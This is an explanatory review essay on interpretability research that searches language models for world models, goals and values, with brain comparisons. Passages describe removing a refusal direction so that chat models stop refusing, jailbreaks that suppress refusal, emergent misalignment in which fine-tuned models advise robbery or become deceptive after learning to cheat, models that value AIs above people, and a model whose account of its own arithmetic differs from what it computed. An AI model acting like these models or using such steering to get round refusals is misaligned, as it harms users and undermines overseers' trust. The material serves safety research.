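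These results are good evidence of abstraction but weak evidence of a world model. Casto and colleagues note that the human language network also represents a sentence similarly across languages and paraphrases, yet they consider its understanding shallow. A model could use the same representation of an apple in three languages without representing where any particular apple is.

### The case for rules of thumb

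Some researchers think language models get the right answers with many local rules rather than one coherent model of the world. Some of the best evidence comes from texts about objects in boxes. Tang and colleagues found that when a text says to remove a hat from a box, CodeLlama-13B marks the hat as removed, which makes the model less likely to name it later. Probes could decode a mark at both the word "hat" and the box number, but only erasing the one at "hat" brought the hat back into the answer. The model therefore seemed to treat the hat as gone from every box, not just the one it was removed from.

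This rule always works if each object appears in only one box, as in the original test. The researchers predicted that it would fail on new texts, such as one where the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove a hat from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the hat in about 60% of these failures. Both models also made mistakes when two boxes contained the same kind of object. When an object was removed and later put in another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time.

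To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to determine that it ends in 5, then combines them to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model also uses some of its addition features when the text contains no explicit sum. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helped it predict the end time of an astronomical observation and the publication year of a journal article.

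A world model should also give consistent answers to different questions that depend on the same fact. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models an object's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. They then trained an edit that changed the colour Qwen2.5-3B reported in every test item, but it never changed the model's answer about who should get the object. A different edit changed the recipient every time but the reported colour only 32% of the time.

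The model therefore seems to contain two copies of the colour, one used for reporting and one for reasoning. But the result could also be due to the timing of the edits, which the researchers made at layer 34 of 36, when the model may already have determined who gets the object. In Falcon3-3B, they used layer 13 of 22, and changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Each figure comes from a single training run of the edit. Repeating the experiment at several layers would help to separate the two explanations.

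Incoherence can also go unnoticed in a model that predicts well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested models trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The models did well on existing tests for world models, but stricter measures showed that their implied worlds were much less coherent than they seemed. Drożdż and Heilbron say the navigation model predicted almost perfectly even though its map of the city was spatially incoherent. Such a model can fail when the task changes slightly.

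A language model can use both an intermediate fact and a shortcut to answer the same question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that it worked out "Texas" as an intermediate step and also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it had used the intermediate step.

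The evidence for world models comes mostly from successful edits in short, simple texts, and the evidence for rules of thumb mostly from failures in texts designed to expose them. Together they suggest that models represent and use parts of a situation but do not reliably combine them into a consistent whole. The models in these studies are far weaker than the best current ones, and most had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that writes down the contents of each box as it goes has less need for an internal record. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples may overrepresent computations that are easy to interpret.

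### What brain comparisons add to the search

Casto and colleagues list brain systems for minds, objects and places, so researchers can look for each kind of content separately in models. The localizer tasks used to find such systems in the brain also provide controls, such as comparing false beliefs with outdated photographs. Using circuit analysis, Han and colleagues found reasoning neurons mainly in the middle and late layers, which narrows the search.

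Steele and colleagues gave models texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in somebody's belief or in the past. An edit trained to control which colour the model reports for one of these contexts also worked on the others, far more often than a random edit of the same size. Beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts, whereas the brain has a network for thinking about beliefs. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because keeping a belief apart from reality is only one part of theory of mind. A model could use the same mechanism to keep beliefs and paintings apart from reality, and still have separate machinery for working out what somebody believes.

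Models may also help answer questions about the brain. Casto and colleagues do not know whether the language network sends information only to the relevant system or to all systems at once. No current method records human brain activity with enough detail and coverage to show which, but researchers can trace every connection in a model.

Brain recordings cannot establish that a model has a world model, because a match between the recordings and the model's internals shows only that they share information, such as the game states in the video game study. Even in people, activity in the relevant brain area does not show that they have understood the text, because someone can try to picture a scene and fail, as Casto and colleagues note.

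People are also an imperfect standard for coherence, since they lost track of objects more often than the large models did in Drożdż and Heilbron's experiment. A stronger test would be to edit a model's representation of where Ana's apples are and ask several questions that depend on it. If the edit moves the apples from the kitchen to the garden, the model should change its answers about where Ana has to look, whether rain will wet the apples and whether Ben can reach one from the garden bench.

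## Where goals and values could be found in a model

Suppose Ana is away, and Ben asks a language model to forge a note in which she tells a neighbour to give him her apples. A researcher who looks for "goals" or "values" inside the model could be looking for any of these:

- knowledge of what somebody else wants, such as that Ben wants the apples
- knowledge of a moral norm, such as that forging a note is wrong
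- a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing to write the note
- an aim that the model itself pursues across situations, such as keeping Ana's apples safe

A con artist knows what the victim wants and knows that fraud is wrong, but commits it anyway. A disposition can also exist without an aim behind it. The model might refuse Ben's request only because it resembles requests that its developers trained it to refuse, and then help him when he asks for a friendly message "on Ana's behalf". A model that aimed to keep the apples safe would refuse both requests and might also warn Ana. Its actions would vary with the situation but serve the same result. A world model is not enough for this because it represents where the apples are but not where the model aims to keep them.

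### Valuation in the human brain

People judge what is worth having or doing largely with the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low on the inner side of the frontal lobes) and the striatum. These areas belong to neither the language network nor the multiple demand network. Comparing a model with only those two networks therefore leaves out the brain system most relevant to values.

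Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review what neuroscientists know about the brain's reward circuits, which include the striatum and neurons that release dopamine. These neurons change their firing in line with

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If Ana expects three apples from a tree and finds five, the error is +2, and she will expect more from that tree next time. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the same quantity.

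The brain itself generates reward from things such as food, water, affection and social recognition, many of which lose their appeal once a person has had enough. People also learn to value things that no gene specifies, such as money. Songbirds are a well-studied example of this kind of learning. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire in bursts when its own singing sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse.

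Mineault and colleagues also summarise a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He divides the brain into a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate drives, and a much larger "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex. Byrnes thinks the adult learning subsystem is too complex to understand directly, so researchers should study the innate drives that shaped it. A language model has no built-in equivalent of these drives to study. Developers do use rewards in reinforcement learning, but they calculate them outside the model, and only the resulting changes to its weights remain in it. If a model has values, they are in its learned weights, which are the counterpart of the subsystem that Byrnes considers hardest to interpret.

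### What questions about goals and norms can locate

Some of Han and colleagues' social-reasoning tasks are about goals and norms. In one, the model has to infer what Ali wants from Ali's daily trips to the gym or, in a second version, to a library. In another, it has to judge whether it is appropriate to open a package addressed to a sibling. Neurons that affect these answers carry knowledge about Ali or about norms, and a model could have that knowledge without wanting anything.

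If a model had an aim of its own, attribution patching would probably miss it. The method leaves out whatever is the same in both versions of a question, and a model that aims to be helpful has that aim in both. To find such an aim, researchers would need pairs of cases in which the facts stay the same but the model's behaviour changes.

### Directions for refusal

Refusal provides such a change in behaviour. The method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is to average a chat model's running vectors over harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. The difference is a direction r, which researchers can then remove from any running vector h:

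h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and h · r̂ measures how far h extends along it. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped them from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Refusal now seems too complex to be described by a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and because the request is too vague. Their directions differ, but categories with similar reasons for refusal have directions that lie closer together. Steering along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggests this is because the categories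 share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each refusal.

*HARC* (2026) finds separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the Llama model, the two diverge most in late layers. *HARC* hypothesises that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a model could represent Ben's request as harmful and still forge the note. This is the difference between knowing a norm and being disposed to follow it, and a probe for harmfulness alone would not detect it.

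### Characters learned from text

Some dispositions affect many kinds of behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice on one subject. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

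To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test questions rose after the bad training. They then steered the model with 1,000 promising features, one at a time, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

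The strongest of the ten features responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

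The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its change in activation separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, whereas the behavioural tests detected misalignment only once that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

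Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was relatively easy. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they could compare each model with a copy from before a brief period of training. A search for unknown values in a finished model would have neither advantage. Training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. Such an easy reversal is easier to explain if the bad training changed which character the model played than if it gave the model a new aim, although the experiment does not rule out a new aim.

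*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

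These results make it hard to separate the model's knowledge of others from its own dispositions. The toxic persona feature is active when the model reads a villain's words, and it makes the model talk like a villain. If a monitor finds the feature active, the model might be summarising a crime novel or about to give criminal advice. To tell which, researchers would have to check what the model does next, or what happens when they suppress the feature.

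### Consistent preferences

If a model had aims of its own, its choices should be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula fitted the model's choices as well as possible:

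P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the result into a probability. If x's utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted such utilities better. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report some troubling values, including cases in which a model valued AIs above people.

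Consistent answers alone are limited evidence that a model has goals or values, because a model that had learned how one well-defined character would answer would also answer consistently. Answering "A" or "B" about a hypothetical world also doesn't show that the model would work to bring that world about.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the running vector at the end of the task's text. On new tasks, predictions and utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left whole topics out of the training data, the correlations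 were still 0.83 and 0.87.

The probe's weights define a direction, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. In Gemma, they added this direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on the sign and strength of the change. The largest changes were only 6% of the running vector's typical length, and random directions of the same size had no effect.

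The preference vector follows the character that the model is playing. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones when Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points above them when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The words of the conversation do not easily explain this reversal, because a probe trained on a separate text-encoding model scored harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 points for the assistant and 1.01 for the evil character.

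Different characters seem to share part of this machinery. The assistant's probe predicted the evil character's utilities with a weak positive correlation of 0.24. The two characters' utilities correlated at −0.15, so a probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences should have done badly. Steering with the assistant's vector also controlled the choices of six other characters, moving the average probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

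The preference vector functions more like the brain's valuation areas than like the language or multiple demand network, because it puts very different tasks on one scale and affects which one the model chooses. It may represent something broader than preference, since it also distinguishes true statements from false ones. It doesn't seem to contain a fixed aim either. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences shared by all the characters, though such preferences might be expected if a single agent with its own aims were playing them all.

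This matters for safety monitoring because researchers often train a probe on a model's usual behaviour and then use it to detect problems. A high reading on the preference vector means that a task appeals to the current character, and a task that appeals to an evil character could be harmful. Adding the vector to Gemma's activations made the evil character more evil, and it could override the ordinary assistant's refusals of harmful requests.

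### A model with built-in brain-like modules

Developers might find values more easily if they built a model from separate parts. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) describes such models, called MiCRo, built from small Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo models. The researchers copied every layer four times to create experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, modelled on the brain's language, multiple demand, theory of mind and default mode networks. At each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one expert.

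Training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers. GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four experts.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same answers.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples of instructions and responses.

The experts stayed specialised through the third stage, although nothing in that stage enforced it. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert harmed most abilities. Early layers mostly used the language expert, and later layers used the other experts more. The researchers had not built in this order.

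The table compares the percentage accuracy of the two Llama models. The ordinary version has no experts, and the "unassigned" version has experts without predefined roles. GSM8K and Minerva test mathematics, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and BBH is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Base model | Version | GSM8K | Minerva | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
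| | Unassigned experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | Unassigned experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

MiCRo beat the version with unassigned experts on seven of these eight scores, but the ordinary version, which has no experts, beat MiCRo on seven of the eight, in some cases by less than the margin of error. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models, but on these scores, giving the experts brain-like roles seems to reduce accuracy slightly compared with having no experts.

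Users can steer MiCRo by keeping only the language expert and one other. In the paper's sample responses, answers without the social expert were logical but lacked empathy. This gives users control over a disposition, or at least over the tone of an answer, but the paper doesn't measure how reliably the steering works.

This kind of separation probably would not make values easier to inspect. None of the four experts corresponds to the brain's valuation areas. The social expert learned from material about irony, emotions and false beliefs, which is mostly knowledge about other people. In the third stage, all the experts learned from general instructions, so a disposition could have developed in any of them, including the language expert. Researchers could add a fifth expert for valuation, but they would have to decide which training sentences express the model's own values and which express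 a character's.

A direct test would be to train MiCRo on bad advice until it became misaligned, then remove one expert at a time. If removing the social expert eliminated the misalignment but left other abilities intact, dividing the model into experts would have made a disposition easier to find. If the misalignment persisted whichever expert was removed, the experts' labels would be little help in finding it.

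The method may also not work in larger models. The largest base model had 3 billion weights. In a more common design, where the experts share attention heads, the intended specialisation did not appear in the larger models tested. Experts in large commercial models may be less separate than they look. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that most of the apparent modularity in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts, disappeared when the researchers tested it causally.

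### Whether the brain is a useful guide to a model's values

A brain-like organisation would narrow the search for goals and values, as it would for world models. If social reasoning depends mainly on a few thousand neurons, researchers studying how a model represents Ben's wishes can start with those neurons instead of examining millions. The contrasts in neuroscientists' localizer tasks would also help.

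Brain recordings could also give researchers something to compare a model with. Botos and colleagues point out that researchers studying a model's internals usually have no other intelligent system for comparison. Recordings of people doing the same task show how another system represents it. AlKhamissi told the magazine Foom that models are "probably" becoming more similar to the brain, and that researchers should think about this much more.

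Mineault and colleagues think neuroscience can help make AI safer by contributing to interpretability. Behavioural tests only detect problems that somebody thought to test for, whereas examining a model's internals might reveal others. Neuroscience and interpretability already share many methods, including ablation, probes and sparse codes.

Values may be spread across many units in a model. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of units in language models have a single clear meaning. They also note that several parts of a model can support the same unwanted behaviour, so removing the units involved may not stop it. Refusal and preference correspond to directions that combine many units, and a search limited to the units for social reasoning could miss these directions.

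A match with the brain is also weak evidence of what a model's goals are. Ana and Ben could read the same story about the apples with very similar brain activity while wanting opposite endings. In the video game study, the match reflected the state of the game, which is the same whether a player wants to win or lose. The localizers meant to find the relevant units have been unreliable too, especially for theory of mind.

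Human brain data are weakest on the kinds of reward that matter most in a search for values. According to Mineault and colleagues, most studies of reward in people isolate a single mechanism, often with a gambling task, and researchers know little about how the brain encodes rewards such as affection or social recognition. Rewards also change with a person's age and situation. Comparisons between models and brains have not been precise enough to identify what the brain is optimising. Even a close match between a model and the brain would offer limited reassurance, because people wage war and favour their own groups. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose copying selected properties of the brain, such as its capacity for cooperation, rather than the whole brain.

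The brain is therefore a better guide to a model's knowledge of other people than to its aims. Researchers found the directions and features for refusal, personas and preferences by comparing a model's own activations and choices, without using brain recordings. Neuroscience may help most in the search for aims through its experimental method of comparing two conditions that differ in only one respect.

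For Ben's request, researchers could keep his wishes and the relevant norm the same and look for a direction that separates when the model protects the apples from when it doesn't. They could then push the model along that direction in new situations, such as when Ben asks for the key to Ana's shed or when the model could warn her. If the model became more protective in all of them, using whatever means were available, and did so while playing different characters, the direction would be a good candidate for an aim. If only its refusals to forge notes changed, the researchers would have found a disposition.
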